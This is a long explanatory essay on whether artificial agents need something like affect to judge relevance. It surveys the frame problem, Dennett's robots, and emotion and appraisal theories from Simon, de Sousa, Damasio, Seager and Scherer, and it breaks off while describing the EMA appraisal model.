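# Whether artificial agents need something like affect to judge what is relevant

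## The relevance problem and what "something like affect" could mean

Any agent that acts in an open world, whether a person, an animal or a machine, could consider far more facts than bear on its present situation or task. It has to pick out the few that do, which is called relevance judgment. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to write programs that reasoned in formal logic about the results of their own actions. They called their version the frame problem, and philosophers later extended the name to the general puzzle of how an agent settles what is relevant without checking everything.

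Some philosophers and scientists think that people judge what is relevant by means of affect, that is, emotions, moods and bodily feelings of good and bad. Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions control what stands out to a person. Critics answer that an emotion can only direct attention to the right thing if the person already understands the situation. The debate continues, and *The frame problem between cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (2026) re-examines how far emotions can explain people's efficiency at finding what is relevant. If emotions do explain it, an artificial agent might need some counterpart to them. But writers mean such different things by "counterpart" and "need" that two of them can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an agent needs one.

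### The puzzle in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes stated the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to represent the world as a set of logical sentences and deduce what would be true after it acted. But the program cannot use a sentence about what an action changes to deduce what the action leaves unchanged.

*The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules. After someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c. After someone moves x to position p, x is at p. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and a program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is blue and in the garden. But the rules imply only that A is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. To be able to infer that A is blue, the programmer has to add sentences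 about what stays the same, which logicians call frame axioms. Two are enough here: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't change its position.

That works, but because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need close to 100,000, nearly all of them stating something obvious, such as that opening a drawer does not change the color of the ceiling.

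One general rule should replace them all, namely that an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, which is called the common sense law of inertia. The rule has to allow for exceptions nobody has thought of yet, but in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If the program learns that it moved A into a pot of paint, for example, it must withdraw its conclusion that A's colour stayed the same.

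The logician Raymond Reiter proposed a way round this in 1980, and Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, tells what became of it. Reiter's rule, in a simplified notation with two moments 0 and 1, is

R₀(x) : M R₁(x) / R₁(x)

Under this rule, if x has property R before the action, and assuming that x still has R afterwards is consistent with everything else, we can conclude that it does. (The M stands for "it is consistent to assume".) Suppose Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are not, and Bob walks in. The rule lets us conclude that Alice is still in the room, and a matching rule for "not in the room" lets us conclude that Carol is still outside. The matching rule doesn't apply to Bob, because entering the room puts him in it, which contradicts the assumption that he is still outside.

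For some years Reiter's rule looked doubtful. McCarthy had proposed a similar rule, which preferred accounts of events that kept abnormal changes to a minimum, and two critics at Yale found a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and fires at Fred. The expected account is that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In a rival account, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. This account is also minimal, because it replaces one abnormal change, Fred's death, with another, the gun's unloading. The counterexample cast doubt on Reiter's rule too, although Lifschitz points out that the critics had not tested it in the form Reiter gave it. Programming practice rescued the rule. In 1987 researchers noticed that the language Prolog, which treats a statement as false when the attempt to prove it fails, had been using a form of Reiter's reasoning all along. Later software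 made the rule a basis for real applications.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Seager agrees in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, but adds that somebody still has to write the description of the world to which the logic applies, and that how inertia should work in that description depends heavily on context.

### Why relevance remained

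Inertia lets an agent assume that the facts it does not reconsider stay the same, but the agent still has to decide which facts to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update the cup's location, but not the room temperature or the teapot's location. If a spoon was standing in the cup, the spoon's location has changed too. A robot that checks its whole database will catch this, but if it knows anything close to what a person knows, it will have to search an enormous database every time it turns a motor. A robot that checks only the facts its goal mentions will be quick but will miss the spoon. Which consequences are worth checking also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the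 cup stood matters instead.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the same difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learned that its spare battery was in a locked room with a time bomb. It found the room and the key, and pulled out the wagon that held the battery. The bomb was also on the wagon. R1 had stored that fact but had not inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb.

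So the designers built R1D1, which deduced the side effects of its plans before acting on them. It had just proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and was starting to prove that the wheels would turn more times than the wagon had wheels, when the bomb exploded. The next model, R2D1, had a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb exploded while R2D1 sat outside the door, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

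R2D1 may have tagged every implication correctly, but it had to derive and inspect each one before dismissing it, so ignoring an implication took as long as thinking about it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, argues that this is hard to avoid in a system built from axioms, because each new axiom permits more theorems, and axioms about relevance add statements that the unwanted theorems are irrelevant without removing any of them. The robot needs to be, in Dennett's words, "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and it has to find the relevant part without going through the rest.

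More knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines it with perfect probabilities for every effect of its plan: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last figure matters, but nothing about the number itself shows that. Fast retrieval would not solve the problem either, for the same reason. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes, but someone first has to think of looking up bananas and mandolins.

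Dennett asks only for expectations that are reliable without being foolproof, a standard people meet even though they sometimes overlook things or lock their keys in the car. People no doubt get by because they stop thinking early, but that doesn't explain why they so often stop in the right place.

The question first came up in logic-based programs, but researchers still study it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates it as prompts in ordinary language to test systems that no one programmed with frame axioms.

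### Within a context and between contexts

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, divided the general problem in two. The intracontext frame problem is deciding which options and consequences to consider once the kind of situation is known. The intercontext frame problem is deciding what kind of situation one is in, when the number of possible situations has no fixed limit and new ones keep appearing.

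Ransom's *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* illustrates the difference between judging what is relevant within a context and recognizing that the context has changed. Whether the lack of milk in a woman's fridge is relevant to her depends on whether she is at the supermarket, whether she has money on her, and whether she is about to go on vacation. If she is at the supermarket with money and no travel plans, the missing milk is relevant, and so are the price and the queue, but the colour of the floor is not. If an earthquake then starts, the milk immediately stops being relevant, and no amount of skill at shopping would help her recognize this. She has to notice that shopping is no longer the context she is in. Ransom compares the student who has memorized many formulas but has yet to learn which real situations call for mathematics, and for which formula.

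Some mechanisms work well within one context but don't help when the context changes. Drawing on a robot model by Barbara Webb, Wheeler describes how a female cricket finds a mate. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves toward that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link hearing to movement, and their timing fits the rhythm of the male's song so closely that a sound with another rhythm doesn't produce the right movements. The cricket therefore doesn't need to sort sounds into relevant and irrelevant. Wheeler thinks a set of such special-purpose mechanisms might eliminate the intracontext problem, but finds it mysterious how any number of them could deal with an open-ended range of new contexts.

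Stored descriptions of stock situations, which AI researchers in the 1970s called frames or scripts, have the same limit. A restaurant script is useful to an agent that knows it is in a restaurant. Dennett remarks that when the world departs from the script, the program typically cannot recover. Adding a rule for choosing the script leaves the same problem, because some wider context is needed to determine which features the rule should use.

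Ransom adds that both problems arise for belief as well as action. Someone working out what to believe has to decide which evidence counts and which stored knowledge to apply to it, and an account of how people choose what to do may not explain how they make these decisions.

### Relevance and salience

Salience is how strongly something draws attention, whether or not it is relevant. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary that researchers with rival views agreed on, shows a display of twelve shapes in which the viewer has to find the circle. Most of the other shapes are green diamonds, but one diamond is red. The red diamond is salient but irrelevant to the task, and the viewer would search better without processing it.

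Eye-movement researchers such as van Heusden, van Zoest and colleagues (2022), in *An attentional limbo*, treat saliency (local contrast) and the viewer's goals as separate influences on where the eyes go. Brain recordings point to a similar division. In one experiment described in the review *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, monkeys searched natural scenes while researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, a region involved in moving the eyes. Cells there responded strongly to things that mattered for the task but did not stand out.

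The distinction between salience and relevance matters here because de Sousa's proposal is about salience. If emotions control what stands out to an agent, they help it judge relevance only to the extent that what stands out also bears on the situation. A nervous passenger's fear makes every change in the engine's pitch stand out, but it probably gives the passenger no better idea of whether the flight is safe.

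### Meanings of "something like affect"

At least five different things could count as something like affect in an artificial agent. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

- An evaluative signal used only in training. An evaluative signal is any quantity that scores states or actions as better or worse. Reward, the number that a learning agent is trained to increase, is the standard case. Engineers use it to shape the agent and may switch it off before the agent goes to work.
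- A valence signal active during judgment. Some quantity still marks things as better or worse while the agent is judging, and it changes what the agent attends to or does.
- An emotion-like state that redirects processing. The agent goes into a condition, as a person goes into fear, that persists for a time and changes several things together, such as what it perceives first, what it recalls and which goal it pursues.
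- A signal tied to a body that can be harmed. The signal registers the state of something on which the agent's own continuation depends, such as its energy supply or its tissue.
- A felt state. There is something it is like for the agent to be in it.

The list is ordered by how demanding each item is, but a more demanding item does not always include the less demanding ones. A bodily signal can work without being felt, and a person can have a feeling that redirects nothing. Authors also move between the items without saying so, partly because they use the same words for different items. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, as Ransom reads him, uses "valence" for how good or bad an emotion feels, which puts it at the far end of the list, whereas a valence signal as defined above need not feel like anything. Ransom adds that other writers on emotion use the word in different and sometimes conflicting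 ways. Seager's account also clearly belongs at the far end, since it holds that emotions work by making values appear in conscious experience.

The thesis is also easier to defend if affect is defined broadly. Ransom raises the possibility that a broader class of emotions offers more resources for solving the frame problem. But a broader definition also makes the thesis less informative. If any score used in training counts as affect, then "this system needed something like affect" means nearly the same as "this system needed training of the usual sort", which hardly anyone would dispute.

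### Meanings of "need"

Ransom separates the claim that emotions solve the frame problem from the weaker claim that they help to solve it, and applies each to the intracontext and intercontext problems, which gives four hypotheses. Whether an agent requires affect is a further question. Affect is required if an agent cannot judge relevance without it, helpful if the agent judges relevance better with it, and sufficient if nothing else is needed. It could therefore be helpful without being required, or required without being sufficient.

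Each claim needs different evidence. One agent that judges relevance well without a given kind of affect refutes the claim that every agent requires that kind. It does not refute the claim that human beings require it, because a human brain may have no other way of doing the job. A patient who loses emotional responses and then makes poor decisions shows at most that human judgment depends on those responses. The claim that affect is sufficient is false if an agent can have the affective signal and still miss what matters. Dennett's R1, though fictional, is a suggestive example. Its only task was to fend for itself, and the battery was its own energy supply, so if any robot has something to lose, R1 did, yet it pulled the bomb out with the battery.

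An agent might also require an evaluative signal only while it learns what is relevant, and not when it later judges relevance. The review *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* describes an experiment that shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a signal is active during judgment. During training, participants searched for targets, one of which earned a higher reward than the others. The review presents the later test as a case in which something drew attention although it was neither relevant to the current goal nor physically salient. The earlier reward still affected attention. The brain may have assigned the old target a value afresh each time it appeared, which would be a valence signal active during judgment. Or training may have changed how the visual system weighted the target's features, so that the effect was a trace of an earlier signal and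 required no new evaluation.

An imaginary household robot shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Engineers train it with rewards for good shopping decisions and then freeze its settings. One evening there is no milk in the fridge, but the owner leaves on vacation in the morning, so the robot correctly judges that the missing milk does not matter and keeps it off the shopping list.

If a training signal counts as something like affect, this robot had it, and a defender of the thesis can say that the robot would never have learned about vacations without it. But the engineers can copy the finished settings into a second robot, which then makes the same decision without ever having received a reward. So even on the weakest reading, it matters whether the agent itself must have received the signal or whether it is enough that the signal was used at some point to produce its settings.

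If the signal has to be active during judgment, the robot's training record is not enough to show that it has one. Someone has to find a quantity inside the robot that marks the wasted carton of milk as bad, then check whether suppressing it changes the shopping list. If the thesis requires an emotion-like state, an earthquake is a better test than the vacation, because it lets us check whether anything interrupts the shopping and whether a plain learned classification of "emergency" could have interrupted it just as well. A program on a server, with no battery to run down and no body to damage, could have written the same list. The owner also could not tell from the list whether the robot had felt anything about the milk.

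## Emotions as the answer to the frame problem

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs meant to simulate human thinking left out three of its features: it is part of a process of growth and development, it is bound up with feelings, and it serves several motives at once. Simon (1967), one of the founders of AI, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He left growth and development for another paper and described how such a program could include emotion and multiple motives. Later writers connected the task he gave emotion with the frame problem.

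### Emotion as an interrupt

People can attend to only a few things at once, so Simon assumes that they mostly do their tasks one at a time. A program with the same limit can arrange its work as a hierarchy. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls "walk the length of a block", which calls a step with the left foot and then one with the right. The program can serve several needs if it queues each new goal until it finishes the current one. It also needs rules for stopping. It can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when time has run out (Simon's "impatience"), or when a set of methods has failed ("discouragement"). Despite the names, these rules require only a clock and a checklist, and Simon holds that a program can serve several goals in this way without any special mechanism for emotion.

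The queue fails when something cannot wait. A pedestrian who hears a car skidding should not wait until the end of the block to get out of the way. An agent therefore needs an interrupt system that watches for urgent conditions while the main task continues, and sets that task aside when one arises. The trigger can be a loud noise, a bodily need that passes a threshold, or a memory that brings on anxiety. The response may be elaborate. In a trained soldier, for example, the sound of approaching aircraft sets off a series of purposeful actions.

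In Simon's account, emotion is the interrupt, and he largely ignores the racing heart and the feelings that follow from it. The account also explains why people become emotional when urgent demands reach them unexpectedly in unfamiliar circumstances. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a skilled cyclist can do both with fewer interruptions and less emotion. Dealing with other people involves more emotion than most other activities because they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings.

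An interrupt is easy to build. Simon points out that EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, already interrupted its learning to attend to a new syllable. Few people would say EPAM had emotions, and its designers had specified in advance the one kind of event that should interrupt it. An agent in an open world has no such list. Simon relies instead on rough cues, such as intensity and surprise, and on associations the agent has learned. Ransom judges that his proposal doesn't directly address the frame problem, and it does leave a large part of the problem unsolved. An interrupt makes the pedestrian stop walking, but it doesn't determine which facts about the street to think about next.

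Later theorists built on the idea of an interrupt. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed a related theory in which emotions arise as disturbances when an agent's goals conflict or something interrupts them. Evans (2000), in *Rethinking Emotion*, called his own version "the interruption theory".

### De Sousa on salience

De Sousa asks what people think about, as well as when they stop. He took up this question in 1979 and explicitly connected it to the frame problem in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). Like Dennett's R2D1, a person seems to have to retrieve a fact before dismissing it as irrelevant.

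Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, gives several reasons why reasoning alone cannot select what is relevant. Checking every stored fact would take too much work, and someone facing a mugger would not have time for it. A person also has to limit which inferences to draw, and the possible inferences may be infinite. De Sousa writes that "No logic determines salience", meaning that logic determines what follows from a premise but not which premise to consider.

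Milona, in *What "Values" Are Emotions About?*, takes up de Sousa's examples of God and the ant, neither of which faces the frame problem. God knows every truth at once and does not need to reason towards any of them. An ant responds only to the information it is built to respond to. People are in between, with far more information than they can use and no fixed list of what to respond to.

De Sousa proposes that emotions select what is relevant by controlling what stands out. *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (Silenzi, 2026) quotes an earlier formulation, in which an emotion is a pattern of salience that covers what one attends to, which questions one pursues and how one draws inferences. For example, a father on a crowded beach looks up and cannot see his small daughter. He notices children in red swimsuits and hardly sees anyone else. He asks where she was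 a minute ago and whether anyone saw her go. When he sees her empty towel, he immediately infers that she has gone into the water. He has stopped thinking about the time of the train home, which he was working out a moment earlier, without first having to examine it and judge it irrelevant.

De Sousa explains how an emotion can shut out so much by comparing it with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not use what the person knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described such systems as informationally encapsulated, meaning that they can use only a limited range of information while they work. De Sousa suggests that emotions "temporarily mimic the informational encapsulation of perception".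 While the fear lasts, most of what the father knows has no influence on him.

Majeed accepts that emotions control salience but doesn't think encapsulation is what enables them to. An emotion feels good or bad and presents its object as good or bad, and that is enough to draw attention to some things at the expense of others. Fear can do this whether it arises by a fast route in the brain that bypasses the person's beliefs or by a slower route that takes them into account. Encapsulation makes the selection faster and less effortful, and keeps the person's other knowledge from overruling it. But that may not be what an agent needs, even under time pressure. Dennett's robot, with a bomb ticking beside its battery, would probably do best if it remembered the escape routes and that bombs are hard to defuse.

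Two emotions can also highlight different things. In Milona's example, someone deciding whether to take time off work for a family vacation is afraid of how the boss will react and enthusiastic about time with the family. Suppose the fear showed only that the boss's reaction deserves fear, and the enthusiasm only that the vacation deserves enthusiasm. The person would still have to work out how one bears on the other, with no limit on what might be relevant, and so would face a version of the frame problem again. Milona concludes that emotions present considerations as reasons to act. The boss's annoyance then appears as a reason to stay and the family time as a reason to go, and the person can weigh them. This proposal modifies the theory without rejecting it, and the theory needs something like it because most decisions involve more than one emotion.

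### Paradigm scenarios and the pilot

Most things that frighten adults cannot have frightened them from birth. De Sousa explains how emotions come to fit new situations through what he calls paradigm scenarios. A paradigm scenario pairs a type of situation, which contains the typical objects of an emotion, with a set of normal responses to that situation. Small children learn their first scenarios in daily life. Stories, art and culture reinforce and refine these scenarios, so biology determines which responses count as normal at first, but culture soon helps determine them too.

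Seager applies this to a pilot who sees a red warning light on the instrument panel and is instantly terrified. Nobody is born afraid of small red lights, and a passenger who saw the same light might not be alarmed. The pilot has spent years learning what the light can mean from instructors, simulators and accident reports. This training has linked the light to a scenario in which an aircraft fails in flight, and linked that scenario to fear, an emotion that existed long before aircraft did.

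When the light comes on, seeing it is enough to produce fear, and the pilot does not need to recall the training and deduce that there is danger. The fear shifts the pilot's attention from the conversation with the co-pilot and the planned arrival time to the altitude, the engine readings and the nearest runway. The response can be both fast and well informed because the pilot's knowledge shaped the scenario beforehand.

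Seager likes the theory partly because it also explains failures. One of his examples is a worker who cleaned the tanks of gasoline trucks. The standard procedure was to fill a tank with water to force out the flammable vapour. The worker came back after an hour to check the water level, could not see into the dark tank, and lit a cigarette lighter. He almost certainly knew everything he needed to infer the danger, and the inference takes one easy step. If people found relevant facts by reasoning, their mistakes should cluster where the reasoning is long or the information obscure. De Sousa's theory makes a mistake like this easier to understand. Presumably the dark tank called up the ordinary scenario of needing a light, and nothing frightened him, so the vapour never came to mind.

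This explanation is suggestive, but it was constructed after the event. A theory that emotions pick out what is relevant, but sometimes fail to, needs an independent way to tell what a person felt at the time, and the story of the tank does not provide one.

### Somatic markers, step by step

De Sousa describes what emotions do for thinking but not how they do it. Damasio proposed a mechanism in 1994 to explain the behavior of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. According to Ransom, these patients could still work out how to reach a goal but were strikingly unable to make wise decisions about their own lives, or sometimes any decision at all.

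For example, a restaurant owner might take on a charming partner who turns out to have been cheating her.

1. **Outcome.** She discovers that her savings are gone.
2. **Bodily reaction.** Her stomach tightens and her heart pounds.
3. **Stored association.** Her brain links this kind of situation, a charming stranger with a business proposal, to that bodily state. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds the link.
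4. **Reactivation.** Years later another charming stranger proposes a partnership, and the link brings the bodily state back. It can do so through the body itself, so that her stomach tightens again. Or it can take a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as-if" loop, in which the brain areas that represent the body behave as if the stomach had tightened, although it has not.
5. **Marking.** The unpleasant state attaches to the option of accepting. She drops the option at once, or looks at it with suspicion. A good outcome in the past would have drawn her towards it.

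She still has to think about the options that remain, but she saves effort because there are fewer of them. Damasio wrote that markers "assist the deliberation by highlighting some options". She does not need to notice the marker. Damasio, Everitt and Bishop (1996), in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, distinguish overt markers, which let a person consciously judge an option to be dangerous, from covert ones, which bias the choice without the person being aware of them.

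The as-if loop matters for artificial agents because, if a representation of the body can replace an actual bodily reaction at the moment of choice, a machine without a biological body but with some model of a bodily state might be able to use the same mechanism. The meaning of Damasio's markers would still depend on a body, though, since the brain learned them from what had happened to its own.

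"Assisting deliberation" could mean several things. Linquist and Bartol (2012), in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, divide a decision into stages and ask what a marker might do at each. In the restaurant owner's case, the possibilities are these:

- Recognizing that there is a decision to make. A vague unease alerts her that the friendly chat has become a business offer.
- Generating options. The marker heightens her attention and working memory, and it occurs to her that she could offer the stranger a job instead.
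- Deliberating. The marker helps her identify what bears on the decision, such as the stranger's reluctance to show any accounts, or it limits how long she spends thinking about it.
- Evaluating. Each option has a good or bad feeling attached, and she ranks the options by these feelings.
- Acting. She has already decided to refuse, and the marker gives her the push to say so.

Only some of these roles would help with relevance. A marker that motivates the owner to refuse acts after she has judged what matters, and a marker can rank options only after someone has thought of them. Linquist and Bartol conclude that markers most likely act at the start or end of the decision process, in recognizing decision points or in motivating action. If they only motivate action, the hypothesis could be true without helping to solve the frame problem. If they help people recognize decision points, they would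 bear on the harder half of the problem, because the owner has to notice that she is no longer in the situation she thought she was in.

### Evans on searching and stopping

Dylan Evans restated the proposal in terms of search, partly to avoid the quarrel over what the frame problem is. A chess player who examined every move, every reply and every reply to that would never move. Any practical search therefore needs a strategy for deciding where to look first and a test for deciding when to stop. According to Evans's search hypothesis, emotions supply both when people think through the consequences of their actions. The restaurant owner's unease would lead her to consider first what happens if the partner is dishonest, and a feeling that she has seen enough would end the search.

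Ransom points out that this search problem is the part of the intracontext frame problem that concerns which consequences to consider. Evans offers the hypothesis as an account of what emotions typically do, not as part of their definition, and thinks it can be evaluated only alongside a specific theory of what emotions are. Damasio's theory is an obvious candidate.

Simon's programs stop searching when time runs out or when a result is good enough, and in his theory neither condition involves emotion. So a search can end without emotions. Evans's hypothesis is interesting only if emotions end a search at better points than a clock would, or if people's sense of "good enough" is itself an emotion.

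### Seager's projected values

In most of these accounts, an emotion acts on an existing perception or thought. Seager argues instead that all perception is emotional, and that values appear in experience much as colours do.

A ripe tomato looks uniformly red. The physical facts behind its colour are complicated, and it is hard to find a single physical property that all red things share. Many philosophers conclude that the mind represents objects as having a simple property that nothing in nature quite matches. Seager thinks the same is true of danger, attractiveness and fairness. In his view, the mind projects these simple properties onto the world, and people experience them as belonging to the things around them. He disagrees with de Sousa, who takes values to be real features of the world that emotions detect.

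Projected values would be useless for judging relevance if they could attach to anything. Seager ties them to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the things an environment offers an animal, good or bad. Firm ground affords walking, and a cliff edge affords falling. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the place, since a pond's surface supports an insect but not a dog. A physical description of the affordances in even a simple scene would be unmanageably complex, but we experience them just as attraction or threat. The pilot sees a red light as terrible straight away, without first working out its importance.

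If this is right, the agent never faces the whole collection of facts that Dennett's robots had to sort, because it already experiences the few that matter as mattering. Something must still connect the projected values to the right affordances. Seager attributes this to natural selection, since animals whose experience marked the wrong things as valuable tended to die. More sophisticated triggers, such as the warning light, later became attached to the old responses and kept the link to what matters.

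Seager admits that it is "a big assumption" that emotions direct attention to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet give the neurological details. He also declines to say how organisms detect affordances, because he says his account does not depend on it. But much of the difficulty now lies in explaining that detection. A knife affords cooking in one situation and injury in another, so whatever detects the affordance must already be sensitive to the situation, as critics such as Ransom argue.

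### An agent without emotions

These authors do not all claim to solve the same problem. Damasio never mentions the frame problem, and Seager describes a "generalized" frame problem that includes sorting objects into kinds and keeping to the point in conversation, as well as choosing actions. Put in Wheeler's terms and taken to their conclusions, the accounts lead to roughly the following claims and predictions.

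| Author | Part of the frame problem | What an agent without emotions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | Intercontext, in part: when to abandon one task for another | Finish what it is doing while the building burns |
| De Sousa | Mainly intracontext: which facts and inferences to consider | Become paralysed by everything it could consider |
| Damasio and colleagues | Intracontext: which options to deliberate about | Reason competently, but decide slowly or badly |
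| Evans | Intracontext: which consequences to explore, and when to stop | Search without end, or stop in an arbitrary place |
| Seager | Both | Register the scene without anything in it appearing to matter |

The prediction that an emotionless agent would be paralysed is weaker than it looks, because a time limit would make it act promptly on whatever it had considered by then. The serious prediction is that it would often have considered the wrong things. Quickly narrowing down what to consider is useful only if the right things remain. Silenzi makes a related distinction between promptness and adequacy, and finds that de Sousa and Damasio mainly offer an explanation of promptness.

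Two other philosophers make the bolder claim that emotions also help people select the right things to consider. Catherine Elgin starts from the regress that scripts face, since each rule for choosing what to consider needs another rule to determine when it applies. Silenzi illustrates the difficulty with a diner who is reading a menu when an alarm sounds and smoke appears at the window. Neither a program for reading menus nor a program for dealing with fires contains the instruction to switch from one to the other. Elgin answers that emotional salience keeps the question of which rule to use from arising. The smoke grabs the attention of the diner, who acts without asking what justifies attending to it.

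Christopher Hookway extends the claim to belief. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each has also been "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet people expect the next emerald to be green and find the alternative absurd. Hookway thinks that no explicit rule fully accounts for this preference, and that it rests partly on an immediate feeling of comfort with one generalization and discomfort with the other. An agent without such feelings could have the same evidence as a person, and unlimited time to consider it, and still not know which regularities to rely on.

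## Appraisal theories: relevance assessed before emotion

De Sousa's theory describes what fear does to the father's thinking after he sees his daughter's empty towel on the beach. Appraisal theorists ask why the towel frightens him in the first place, when it doesn't frighten the stranger lying next to it. They answer that he has already assessed the towel against something he cares about, his daughter's safety, and that his fear results from this assessment. If they are right, an agent has to find at least some things relevant before it has any emotion about them.

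The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus founded appraisal theory in the 1960s. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) defines appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being. An event matters if it satisfies or obstructs the person's "concerns", a term borrowed from Nico Frijda that covers needs, attachments, values, beliefs and current goals.

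The theory is attractive mainly because it explains why one event can produce many emotions. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report a survey of more than 3,000 working adults who imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43% said they would feel anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humour, and many chose more than one. An appraisal theorist would expect these people to differ in what they think the remarks mean for the friendship, or in whether they think they can do anything about the situation.

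Most appraisal theorists accept that an emotion, once it has started, affects later appraisals, and few think that appraisal is strictly necessary for every emotional response. So they can agree with de Sousa that the father's fear controls what he notices next. They disagree with him only if he holds that emotion also makes the first selection of what is relevant.

### Scherer's sequence of checks

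Klaus Scherer's version of the theory specifies the order of events in most detail. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005), in *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion*, illustrate parts of it with a flowerpot that hits someone on the head. The person's mind checks the event in four steps:

1. **Relevance.** Is the event new, meaning sudden, unfamiliar or unpredicted? Is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself? Does it affect a goal or need? A falling flowerpot is sudden, painful and a threat to survival.
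2. **Implications.** What caused the event, and was it deliberate? What will probably happen next, and how urgent is it? It matters a good deal whether the wind or an angry partner launched the pot, and whether another is on its way.
3. **Coping.** Can anyone control the situation, does this person have the power to do so, and if not, could they live with it? Nobody can stop a hurricane, but one might call a big brother or put on a helmet.
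4. **Norms.** Does the event fit the person's own standards and those of the group? The victim may be less indignant where throwing pots is a traditional part of marital quarrels.

Sander and colleagues give two reasons for this order. Working out an event's implications takes a lot of processing, so it makes sense to do it only for events that pass a "first selective filter". A person also cannot judge whether they can cope before knowing what they have to cope with. All the checks run at the same time, but each depends on the result of the one before it for a firm conclusion. The body responds to each result as it arrives. A new sound slows the heart and turns the head towards it, and if the next check shows that the sound is unpleasant, the heart speeds up and the body turns away.

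Some brain recordings fit this order. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance* describes an experiment by van Peer and colleagues in which novelty affected brain activity after 200 to 300 milliseconds and pleasantness after 300 to 400. But the participants saw a few new items among many repeated ones, which may have made novelty unusually conspicuous. The sequence also doesn't include goal relevance, the check that matters most for the frame problem.

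Sander and colleagues admit that the goal-relevance check is "rather badly understood at the moment". It has to compare an event's potential consequences with a large set of expectations based on everything the person wants. Yet according to the theory, the person works out the consequences only in the second step, for events that have already passed the first. Dennett's robot R1D1 had the same problem, since it could not tell which effects of pulling out the wagon mattered until it had derived them. Scherer can reply that the first pass uses a rough guess, which later passes refine. That is plausible, but the guess has to be right most of the time, and the theory does not explain how it could be.

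### The amygdala as a relevance detector

Many researchers have regarded the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, as a threat detector. David Sander, Jordan Grafman and Tiziana Zalla proposed in 2003 that it detects relevance more generally. They define an event as relevant if it significantly affects someone's goals, needs or well-being, for better or worse (restated in Zalla and Sperduti, 2013).

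There is good evidence that the amygdala responds to more than threats. *Temporal dynamics of amygdala response to emotion- and action-relevance* cites studies in which the amygdala responded to rewards, novelty, and unemotional things that were relevant to a person's current goal. A pure threat detector should ignore all of these. But these responses don't show whether the amygdala itself determines relevance or receives that information from elsewhere in the brain.

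Patients with brain damage offer a stronger test. When people look for two words in a rapid sequence, they often miss the second, an effect called the attentional blink. They miss it less often if the second word is emotionally charged. *Automatic relevance detection in the absence of a functional amygdala* reports that two patients whose amygdalas were completely destroyed still had this advantage with unpleasant words. An earlier patient had shown no advantage, but that patient's damage extended well beyond the amygdala. So the amygdala probably helps to detect relevance but isn't necessary for it, at least for words whose unpleasantness a person learned long ago. The experiment did not test whether the patients could recognize that an ordinary fact had just become important to a new plan, which may be a different ability.

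### Appraisal as a calculation

Theories of appraisal are easier to examine when someone has to program them. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe a computer model whose name is short for "Emotion and Adaptation". The agent keeps a record of past events, present facts and possible plans. Each state in the record has a utility, which is how much the agent wants or dislikes it, and each future state has a probability. The main appraisal variables are:

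- relevance: whether the state has utility, or could affect another state that does
- desirability: whether it is good or bad for the agent, and how much
- likelihood: how probable it is
- expectedness: whether the agent could have predicted it
- causal attribution: who deserves credit or blame
- controllability and changeability: whether the agent, or anyone else, can alter it

The pattern of values determines the emotion. An undesirable state that may happen produces fear, and one that has happened produces sadness. The corresponding desirable states produce hope and joy. The intensity of a threat is

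intensity = likelihood of the threat × utility of the threatened goal

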